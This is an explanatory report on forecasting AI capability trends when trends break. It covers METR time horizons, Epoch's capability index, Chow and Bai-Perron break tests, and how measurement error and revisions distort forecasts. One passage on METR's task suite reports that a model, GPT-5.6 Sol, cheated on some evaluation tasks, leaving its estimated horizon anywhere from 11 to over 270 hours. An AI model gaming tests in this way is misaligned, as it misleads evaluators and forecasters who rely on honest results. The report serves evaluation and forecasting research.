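# Forecasting AI capabilities and deployment when trends break and data are few

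## What a structural break does to a forecast

AI forecasting means estimating how capable AI systems will become and how widely people will use them. Most such forecasts extrapolate by fitting a curve to past measurements, such as test scores or a company's revenue, and extending it. This works as long as the process that produced the past growth stays the same. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that produces a series, so that a model fitted to earlier data no longer describes it. Michael Clements and David Hendry, in *Forecasting with breaks* (2006), define it more formally as a permanent change in a model's parameters. The period between two breaks is called a regime.

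Progress in AI has already proved several extrapolations wrong. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recalls that in 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne thought computers could do only those tasks for which a programmer could write rules covering every contingency. Deep learning removed that limit within a decade. Economists then described AI as a technology of cheap prediction, which fitted the systems of 2012 to 2019 but not the generative models that followed. Erdil still considers extrapolation the more reliable method for tasks that AI already performs passably, but he objects to it for tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, because there is no trend to extend.

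Forecasters usually plot growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 50 to 100. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals then appears as a straight line whose slope is its growth rate. On an ordinary scale, the same quantity always seems to have just taken off, and it is hard to tell steady doubling from a rising growth rate by eye. The log scale also makes two kinds of break easy to see. In a level shift, the series jumps once and then grows at its old rate, so the line continues parallel to its earlier path. In a slope change, the growth rate changes and the line bends.

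### Two measures of AI capability

Much of the debate about breaks in AI progress concerns two data series. The first is the time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR found that the horizon of frontier models, those at or near the best measured performance when they appear, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

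The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from results on 41 benchmarks (standard tests). *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixed the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Forecasters extrapolate the ECI in points per year, on a linear axis.

A straight line on either chart need not mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If models improved at an even pace, their time horizons would grow faster through the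 easier range, temporarily changing the slope of the trend.

### A toy example

Suppose a quantity has doubled every year and stands at 1 on the day of a break. A forecaster who does not notice the break predicts that it will keep doubling every year. The table compares that forecast with two possible futures. In the first, the quantity starts to double every six months, and in the second, it doubles overnight and then grows at its old rate.

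| Time after the break | Forecast at the old rate | Slope change: value (error) | Level shift: value (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 (1.4×) | 2.8 (2×) |
| 1 year | 2 | 4 (2×) | 4 (2×) |
| 2 years | 4 | 16 (4×) | 8 (2×) |
| 3 years | 8 | 64 (8×) | 16 (2×) |

After the level shift, the forecast stays too low by a factor of 2, and the forecaster can fix it by raising the whole line once. After the slope change, the error doubles every year, so raising the line helps only temporarily.

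The right repair thus depends on which break has happened, and early data do not show which. At one year both futures give a value of 4. At six months the table has 2 for the slope change and 2.8 for the one-off doubling, but only because it assumes the doubling happens all at once. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, point out that shifts in real series usually take time to complete. If the doubling spreads evenly over the first year, the values at six months and one year are exactly 2 and 4, the same as under the slope change, so even perfect measurements at those dates would not distinguish the two breaks.

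Measurement noise makes even a sudden jump hard to identify. Under the slope change, the two observations lie above the old line by factors of 1.4 and 2. A forecaster who assumed a single jump of about 1.7 would miss each by a factor of only 1.19, which ordinary measurement error could explain. The observation at two years, 16 against 8, is the first to separate the futures clearly. Castle and colleagues note that with only one observation after the break, the forecaster cannot even distinguish a break from a measurement error. The forecast should move towards the new point if there was a break, but not if the measurement was faulty.

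Forecasters faced the same ambiguity in November 2026, when METR published a study of progress inside the AI company Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at the model Claude Mythos and the same rate of progress before and after it. He argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out.

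That makes a slope change the better-supported reading for this one company, though it is far from secure. According to Infobae, METR itself cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any acceleration measured against it look larger, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

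### How forecasters measure their errors

A point forecast is a single number, while a predictive distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A forecaster can use the distribution to construct an interval, such as a range that should contain the outcome with 90% probability. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals. If a forecaster's 90% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes, they are too narrow.

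The usual score for point forecasts is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives one large miss more weight than several small ones. Counting errors in doublings makes sense for a quantity that grows by multiples. In the toy example, the slope change produces errors of one doubling after a year and two after two years, so the RMSE is √((1² + 2²)/2), or about 1.6 doublings, a factor of 3. The level shift produces an error of one doubling each time, so its RMSE is one doubling.

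Mean squared error is the variance of the errors plus the square of the bias, which is the average error. Noise around a stable trend adds variance, with misses above and below the forecast that cancel over time, while a break adds bias because the misses fall on the same side. A break also ruins interval coverage. If the forecaster in the toy example had put a 90% interval of a factor of 1.5 on either side of the old line, the slope change would push the outcome outside the interval after seven months, and all later outcomes would stay outside it.

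Researchers test a forecasting method with a backtest, in which they fit the model to data up to a past date and score its forecasts of what came after. A backtest that lies wholly within one regime can mislead badly. In the toy example, a backtest on the years before the break would give the old-rate forecaster a perfect score. Backtests can also mislead, more subtly, when they use revised data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that in March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. A backtest that uses the corrected values for earlier dates gives the model information that no forecaster had at the time.

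### Why forecasts fail: the work of Clements and Hendry

Economists long assumed that a forecast fails because the model is wrong. Clements and Hendry have argued since the 1990s that a wrong model does surprisingly little harm while the world stays the same. Their reasoning starts from a simple equation:

y = θ + β(z − κ) + ε

Here y is the quantity to forecast, θ its long-run mean, z some influence on it, κ the usual value of z, β the strength of its effect and ε random noise. Suppose the forecaster doesn't know about z and leaves it out. Since z is above κ about as often as below it, the effect of the omission averages to zero. The forecasts are less precise but still right on average, and the forecaster can already tell how large the errors will be from how poorly the model fits past data.

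Suppose the forecaster knows the equation perfectly, and θ then moves to a new value θ*. Every forecast from then on is wrong by θ* − θ on average, until the forecaster changes the estimate of θ. If β and κ change but θ does not, the errors become more scattered but still average zero. So a perfect model can fail where a crude one does not, and the parameter that matters is θ, because it sets the average. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, call such changes location shifts and regard them as the main cause of forecast failure. The term covers changes in the slope of a trend as well as in its level.

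Many economic models add a pull towards an equilibrium, such as a usual ratio of spending to income. With γ for the average growth rate, μ for the equilibrium and α for the strength of the pull, the average error in forecasting next period's growth becomes

(γ* − γ) − α(μ* − μ)

where the stars mark values after the break. The model goes on pulling its forecasts back to an equilibrium that no longer exists, and the errors keep the same sign period after period. Clements and Hendry judge shifts in μ the most harmful, because the equilibrium term can be large while growth rates in an economy are small. That ranking need not carry over to AI, where a series may double within months. In the toy example γ rises from one doubling a year to two, and a forecast of the level *h* years ahead adds up the yearly error to *h* doublings.

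Castle and colleagues tested the theory on the 2008 recession. They fitted a dozen methods to British data from 1958 to 2007 and forecast annual output growth one quarter ahead until 2011. A standard model that related growth to inflation and interest rates had an RMSE of 2.0 percentage points, and its forecasts were 1.2 points too high on average. Rewriting the model in terms of changes, with the same estimates, stopped it from pulling forecasts towards the old mean. This reduced the RMSE to 1.1 and left almost no bias.

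This protection can make forecasts less accurate when no break occurs. Unemployment showed no break in that recession, and a similar rewriting raised the RMSE of its forecasts from 0.9 to 1.1. Each test covers a single episode, with at most 14 quarters of growth data and six years of unemployment data, so the exact ranking of methods is not very reliable, but the contrast between the two series matches the theory's prediction.

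Clements and Hendry add that whether a change counts as a structural break depends on the model as well as the world. If a model includes a term for the new regime that takes effect on the right date, the change is not a break for that model. But forecasters seldom know the date or size of a change in advance.

### Why averaging forecasts does not solve the problem

An ensemble combines forecasts from different models or people into one, most simply by taking an equal-weight average. Averaging often improves accuracy because independent errors partly cancel. If each of *n* forecasts has an independent random error with variance σ² and all share a bias *b*, the mean squared error of their average is b² + σ²/n. Adding more forecasts reduces σ²/n but not the error from the shared bias.

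Forecasters who learned from the same old regime share its bias, and averaging their forecasts doesn't remove it. In the toy example, three forecasters who estimated the old doubling time at 11, 12 and 13 months would predict values of 4.5, 4.0 and 3.6 for two years after the slope change. Their average is 4.0, but the true value is 16. Reading their close agreement as a sign of confidence would make matters worse. Clements and Hendry compare averaging to a portfolio of investments because it spreads risks specific to each model but fails when one shock hits all of them.

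In the British test, the average of all twelve methods had an RMSE of 1.2 for annual growth. It easily beat the standard models because it included methods that adapt to breaks. It did worse than the best of those methods because the methods that don't adapt pulled the average upwards.

An ensemble gains more when its members use the past differently. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of artificial monthly series that were identical except for a single large level shift in one, and ran three methods on both. A rule that repeats last year's values lost accuracy only when the shift fell within the last year. A smoothing method that fits the whole history lost a little accuracy after any shift at least six months old. A neural network that uses only the latest 18 months was hardly affected by older shifts but did badly after recent ones. If such methods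 were combined, they would at least not all fail at once after a past break. None of them can predict a break that comes after the forecast date.

### Capability and deployment

A capability forecast predicts what a model can do, usually under test conditions, while a deployment forecast predicts how widely people use it, measured by users, revenue or the share of firms that have adopted it. A break in one series may appear much later in the other, or not at all. METR cautions that an 8-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because METR's tasks come mostly from software work, have clear success criteria and require little background knowledge, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

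Company data suggest that the difference between tests and work matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own staff give to AI. He finds that the length of task AI handled inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months at one company is a short series, with every ambiguity of the toy example, but it shows that a benchmark trend cannot be assumed to match the trend in use.

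Deployment forecasts also contain capability forecasts, sometimes without stating them. Erdil criticizes an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The estimate starts from the finding that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and assumes that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those. That leaves under 5% of tasks, each with a modest saving. Erdil accepts the result for a somewhat better version of existing language models. But he objects that the calculation holds the 20% fixed for a decade, when it describes only what AI could do at the time researchers estimated it.

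## How AI progress is measured, and how uncertain each data point is

Each point on METR's and Epoch's charts is an estimate from a statistical model, and its error can exceed a year's progress. Anyone fitting a trend to these points needs to know how the two organisations produce them and which are least reliable.

### Estimating a time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced TH1.1, the task set used for most of the current estimates. It has 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, grouped into 79 families by common structure. A program scores each answer.

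METR then times skilled people on the same tasks. About four engineers usually attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the ordinary average on a log scale. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by Nguyen and Fithian, reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

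Next, each AI model attempts the tasks several times, and METR records every run as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people time t, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

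Actual curves are shallow. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.58, which gives the model a 70% chance of completing a one-hour task and a one-in-three chance of completing a 16-hour task. A shallow curve makes the horizon sensitive to small changes in success rates. Raising the success rate from 50% to 55% would lengthen this horizon by about 40%.

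The precision of a measurement depends mainly on the number of different tasks. Running an AI repeatedly on the same task helps less, because an AI that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs by one AI on one task were unanimous, either all successes or all failures. If the runs were independent, about 60% would have been unanimous.

METR uses release dates only after these steps, when it plots the horizons against them, so nothing in the method forces the points onto a straight line.

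### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The ECI has to compare models that took different benchmarks, and 60% on one benchmark may mean much more than 60% on another. Epoch solves this with item response theory, a family of methods for exams in which students answer different questions. The calculation estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of those who take them at the same time:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

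C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. With a slope of 1, a score increase from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, as does an increase from 88% to 95%. With a slope of 2, each counts as half a unit.

If a model has been tested on two benchmarks, its scores can be used to compare their difficulty. Suppose it scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, both with a slope of 1. Its capability is then 2 units above the difficulty of the old benchmark and 1 unit below that of the new one, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. A later model tested only on the new benchmark can then be placed on the same scale. Because all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes are estimated together, adding a new benchmark can change the capability estimates of old models that nobody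 has retested.

The distances between ECI scores depend on the choice of σ. No test result shows that going from 50% to 73% takes the same improvement as going from 88% to 95%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the test scores about as well and space the models differently, but it would hardly change their order.

METR's formula has the same form, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. METR bases the difficulty on how long tasks take humans, whereas Epoch estimates it from AI results alone. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off, because human time gives METR's measure a unit that people understand, but doing without it lets Epoch combine many benchmarks.

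### The limits of the task suite

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model mostly completes and tasks that it mostly fails. METR's suite has begun to run out of tasks that the strongest models mostly fail. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. Most of it lies above the estimate because the suite has few tasks hard enough to rule out a very long horizon.

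The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and there are few of them. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, TH1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, which he remembered as 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. That range is wider than the gap between Opus 4.6 and the previous leader, GPT-5.2, whose horizon was half as long.

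For the next record-holder, Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours and called any measurement above that level unreliable. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. Because there are so few long tasks, counting some failures as successes removes much of the evidence for where the curve crosses 50%.

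Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and many programmers would have to take weeks off work to attempt one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member doubts that colleagues can create enough new, similar software tasks to keep up. The post also describes AI agents that built imperfect versions of a browser or a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The measured horizons may therefore be too low for very well-specified software work.

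### Revisions and the new task set

METR has revised its estimates repeatedly. For TH1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models with time horizons from the older suite. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed a different software setup, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. A trend going back to 2019 therefore still combines old estimates for early models with new estimates for later ones.

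METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the calculation used before March 2026 subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the measure of fit, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model completes most of the tasks, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and gives too long a horizon. Weak models' horizons came out too short, and both errors made the long-run trend look steeper than it was. The March correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling, which is small compared with the interval for Opus 4.6.

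A larger change followed on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on a new task set, TH2. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes much longer tasks, for which METR estimated how long people would take, and more open-ended tasks that require judgment. One of the open-ended tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

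Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information as putting the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand and need confirmation from METR's own report. Even if the doubling time is right, it barely differs from the four months that Newsroom America gives for the earlier chart. Over a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months produces tenfold growth and one of four months produces eightfold growth, a difference much smaller than the error in a single recent data point.

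### Does human time measure difficulty?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis drops this assumption. It replaces log t in the formula with f(log t), where f is a spline, a smooth curve built from polynomial pieces. The spline is the same for all the AIs, and it can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others, but it can never fall. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the spline, and allows tasks from the same family to be harder or easier together.

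Nguyen and Fithian tested each version on unseen tasks by fitting it to four-fifths of the task families and predicting AI success on the rest. On average, both versions beat the straight-line method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the methods give nearly the same estimates, so the reanalysis hardly changes the latest data points.

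Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's log horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is an exact match), and more closely than the re-estimated horizons did. So METR's figures may be better measures of general ability on the suite than of the length of task an AI can complete. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes barely distorts the trend line, which is somewhat reassuring for forecasters who only extend it. Forecasting a date for month-long tasks, however, requires assuming that difficulty keeps rising evenly beyond the present suite, and the data cannot support that assumption.

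The times recorded for humans to complete the tasks are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, which made the confidence intervals 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If all human times are too long by the same factor, the trend line moves up but keeps its slope. An error that grows with task length, which could arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, would change the slope, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

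In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calculates that METR's original benchmark of 170 tasks had only about three successful timings for each task in the main group. METR recruited the engineers it timed mostly through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, although it also offered bonuses for speed. These are good reasons to distrust the level of the time horizons, but they matter less for the growth rate unless the bias differs between short and long tasks.

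His objections to the tasks themselves bear more directly on growth. METR drew that main group from a collection in which about a third of the tasks have public solutions, so models may have seen the answers in training. If newer models have memorised more of them, the measured trend is too steep. METR also rated its tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work that its tests mostly lack, such as scarce resources or irreversible mistakes. No model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Models have improved greatly since, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put success on its own two-to-four-hour research tasks at only 46% in October.

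### Fitting a trend to uneven data

The simplest way to estimate a growth rate is ordinary least squares, which fits the line that minimises the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. It weights every point equally, even though horizons near the top of the suite are much less precise than those lower down. The imprecise points are also the newest, and points at the end of a series influence the slope most.

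Suppose six models appear two months apart and their horizons double every four months. If METR measures the first five perfectly but puts the last at twice its true value, an unweighted least-squares fit gives a doubling time of 3.1 months. A weighted fit weights each point by the inverse of its squared standard error. If the last point's standard error is about three times as large as the others', it gets about a tenth of their weight, and the estimate becomes 3.8 months.

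Weighting the data points doesn't fully account for their errors, because the errors are not independent. All the models attempt the same tasks, so one wrong estimate of how long a task takes people shifts several neighbouring points together. The points can then lie close to a smooth but wrong curve, and their scatter around it will understate the uncertainty.

A lower bound needs different treatment. In the same example, suppose METR can say only that the last horizon is at least half its true value. A forecaster who enters the bound as if it were a measurement gets a doubling time of 5.6 months. Leaving such models out discards exactly the ones that did best. A censored regression uses what the bound does reveal. For each proposed trend, it asks how probable a result above the bound would have been:

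1 − Φ((log L − a − bx) / s)

L is the lower bound, a + bx is the trend's value for log horizon at release date x, s is the usual scatter around the trend, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A trend fits worse if it makes a result at or above L improbable, but the bound alone does not limit how fast the horizon could grow.

Trend lines usually include only models that set a record, which favours lucky measurements. If METR measures two equally capable models, each with a standard error of one doubling, the higher result will be too high by 0.56 doublings on average. With a standard error of 0.2 doublings, the excess is only 0.11. The errors grow towards the top of the task suite, so the bias grows too and makes the line too steep. A lucky record also keeps slightly better later models off the line if their measurements are ordinary.

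Release dates also add noise. A company may finish a model months before releasing it, or split one large improvement into several small releases. The frontier therefore rises in steps, and a trend that ends just after a step looks faster than one that ends just before it. METR also warns that it measures some models late and skips others.

Forecasters outside the AI companies have only the public series, which may omit the most capable models because companies use them internally first. According to Infobae, Anthropic had reported progress at 1.7 times its earlier pace, and METR's study of the company found a higher figure, 1.9, because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

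### Are the two measures independent evidence?

The ECI and the time horizon both appear to grow faster from 2024 onwards. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence than either measure alone if their errors were independent. If each has an error variance of s² and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is s²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are independent, but reduces it by only a tenth when their correlation is 0.8.

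The errors might be correlated because both measures join easy, older tests to harder, newer ones, and the newer tests may separate models more sharply. METR's original suite combined 66 single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds with longer, multi-step tasks. If a model's success rate on each step improves from 90% to 95%, it gains five percentage points on a single-step task, but its success rate on a task with ten independent steps rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement could therefore look like a speed-up once the multi-step tasks start to determine the results. The ECI may have the same flaw, because many of the benchmarks from around 2024 test multi-step reasoning in mathematics and programming, the main strengths of the "reasoning" models released from that year on.

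The ECI is partly protected because it estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so it can in principle account for a newer test being more sensitive. But this works only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. For time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis shows that the trend holds without a straight-line relation between difficulty and log human time, but its models use one slope for all tasks, so they cannot show whether long tasks separate AIs more sharply.

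The timing is some evidence against a shared flaw. By Lee's figures, the time horizon of frontier models rose from about 30 seconds with GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, so it had passed the single-step tasks about a year before the apparent speed-up. A shared flaw is still possible, because METR fits each curve to the whole suite and the short tasks continue to affect the estimate.

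Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for the speed-up in other data and found none on WeirdML, a benchmark that models work on without external tools. That is consistent with a measurement flaw, but also with a real speed-up confined to the skills that companies have trained hardest. Epoch adds that the current version of WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did show a speed-up focus mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

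The agreement between the two series is evidence of faster progress in programming and mathematics, though weaker evidence than two independent measures would provide. It provides little evidence about other kinds of work. A better test would be to run the models from before 2024 on the newer tasks and estimate a separate slope for each task, but some of those models are no longer available.

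## Deciding whether a trend has changed

When several new AI models score above the trend line for earlier ones, the growth rate may have risen, or a few measurements in a row may have been too high by chance. To judge which is more likely, statisticians fit the data with and without a break in the trend and test whether the break improves the fit by more than chance would.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI applied this approach to an extended version of its index. The data cover 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but only 17 set the records that define the frontier. Epoch concluded that record scores rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards.

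### Testing a date chosen in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. It compares one line through all the data with two separate lines, one for each side of the date:

F = [(S₀ − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

S₀ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the separate lines. There are n points, and each line has k = 2 coefficients, its level and its slope. The top of the fraction is the improvement per extra coefficient, and the bottom is the remaining noise. If the trend hasn't changed, F is usually around 1.

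An obvious date to test is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem step by step before answering. For Epoch's 17 record scores, the squared errors around a single line add up to 237. Fitting one line to the nine records before that date and another to the eight from that date on reduces the total to 133, so F is (104/2) / (133/13), or 5.1. Without a break, F would exceed 3.8 only 5% of the time, so the test indicates a break.

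The test assumes independent errors of equal size, but these data don't meet that assumption. Epoch's confidence intervals for the four record-holders of 2021 and early 2022 are 18 to 33 points wide, while those for recent record-holders are mostly 4 to 7 points wide.

### Searching for the date

Forecasters often choose a date because the chart seems to bend there, which makes a false alarm more likely. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the correct threshold is harder to calculate. In 1993, Donald Andrews calculated it from how large the highest F across all dates tends to be when there is no break. For a test of two coefficients that ignores the first and last 15% of the data, the threshold rises from 3.0 to about 5.9. These values apply to long series without a trend, so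 they are only a rough guide for 17 points. Still, an F of 5.1 would not be convincing if a forecaster had found the date by searching.

A search of Epoch's records finds a clearer break between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, where F is highest, at 11.2. The separate lines rise by 14.6 points a year before the split and 16.0 after it, so the growth rate hardly changes. The break is a pause of almost a year in which no model beat GPT-4. A high F shows only that the two lines differ, so the forecaster still has to check how they differ.

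The steep early line is itself weak evidence. Four of its five points come from a 14-week period and have the widest confidence intervals. The first model in any list of records also counts as a record, however weak it is.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimise the total squared error. It then tests whether adding another break improves the fit by more than a threshold that accounts for having searched for the best date. Each regime needs enough points to estimate a line, because a line through two points always fits perfectly. If the minimum is five points per regime, a series of 17 points can have at most two breaks.

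### Penalties and probabilities

An information criterion replaces the significance threshold with a penalty for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = n ln(S / n) + p ln n

where S is the sum of squared errors and p is the number of quantities that the model estimates. The forecaster calculates it for no breaks, one break, two breaks and so on, and chooses the number with the lowest value.

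Epoch required its two lines to meet, so its break is a bend, which adds two parameters to the model, a new slope and a date. With 17 points, the BIC penalty for these is 2 ln 17, or 5.7, so a bend must reduce the squared errors by at least 28% to be worth including. Epoch tried 5,000 dates and found the best fit at 8 April 2024. The bend reduced the squared errors by 42%, from 237 to 138, and lowered the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0.

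Epoch converts this difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, so the data are 5.7 times as probable with a bend as without one. The probability of a bend also depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. A forecaster who started at 50% should now be at 85%, and one who started at 20% should be at 59%.

A Bayesian change-point model also gives a probability to each possible break date. It multiplies the date's prior probability by how well a break at that date explains the data. If all dates are equally likely beforehand, each date's probability is roughly proportional to S^(−n/2), where S is the squared error with a break at that date and n is the number of data points. With 17 points, a date whose squared error is 10% above the minimum is 45% as probable as the best date, so the probability spreads over many months.

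Epoch measured this uncertainty by refitting the model to random resamples of its data. The 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the new growth rate is between 1.3 and 3.1 times the old one. The model with a bend had a better BIC than the single line in about 80% of 2,000 resamples.

### How little ten or fifteen points can show

Suppose a new record appears every two months and the growth rate rises from 8 to 15 points a year halfway through the series. The table shows the chance that an F test detects the change at the 5% level when the forecaster knows when it happened. Noise is the standard deviation of scores around the trend.

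| Number of records | Noise of 1 point | Noise of 2 points | Noise of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 21% | 12% |
| 12 | 87% | 34% | 18% |
| 15 | 99% | 62% | 33% |

With 12 records and noise of 3 points, the standard error of the change in slope is 6.1 points a year, almost as large as the true change of 7. Epoch's fit has errors of about 3 points over the whole period, although the records since o1-preview scatter by only 1.3 points around their own line. A change is even harder to detect when its date is unknown, because searching for the date requires a higher threshold for F. With 12 records and noise of 2 points, raising the threshold from 5.1 to 9 halves the chance of detecting the change, from 34% to 17%.

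Failing to find a break in such a short series is therefore poor evidence that growth has been steady. If a test does find a break, the estimated change will probably be too large. In the case with 12 records and noise of 3 points, an estimated change must be at least about 14 points a year to be significant, which is twice the true change.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper on which the ECI builds, studies how to detect an acceleration. Epoch AI notes that the paper considers a simple scenario in which the acceleration starts at a single breakpoint, whereas real accelerations might be more continuous. A gradual acceleration takes longer to detect. Suppose a forecaster knows the old trend and the starting date exactly, records appear every two months, and the noise is 1.3 points. A sudden rise in the growth rate from 8 to 15 points a year then takes about six months to detect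 with 80% probability. If the rate instead climbs to 15 gradually over a year, detection takes about twelve months, because after six months scores are only a quarter as far above the old trend as they would be after a sudden rise.

### What changed in 2024?

Epoch says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But its best estimate of when the acceleration began is five months before o1-preview's release, and the 90% interval ends 24 days before that release. Taken literally, the fit implies that reasoning models did not start the acceleration.

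The estimated date may be early because the model's two lines must meet. They cannot represent a sudden jump, so the best fit starts climbing before it. The table compares several models of the same 17 scores. Those with a break at o1-preview take its date as given, while the BIC for the others includes a penalty for any search for a break date.

| Model | Growth before (points a year) | Growth after | Squared error | BIC |
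|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 10.9 | 10.9 | 237 | 50.4 |
| Bend in April 2024 (Epoch) | 8.3 | 15.5 | 138 | 47.0 |
| Jump at o1-preview, same slope | 8.8 | 8.8 | 160 | 46.7 |
| Jump at o1-preview, new slope | 8.3 | 13.5 | 133 | 46.3 |
| Pause after GPT-4 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 87 | 41.9 |

The bend model and both models with a jump at o1-preview have nearly the same BIC. The pause model has a better BIC, but it depends most on the unreliable scores from before 2023. Epoch says leaving those scores out does not substantially change its conclusions. But without them, the slow regime before April 2024 consists of little more than the pause.

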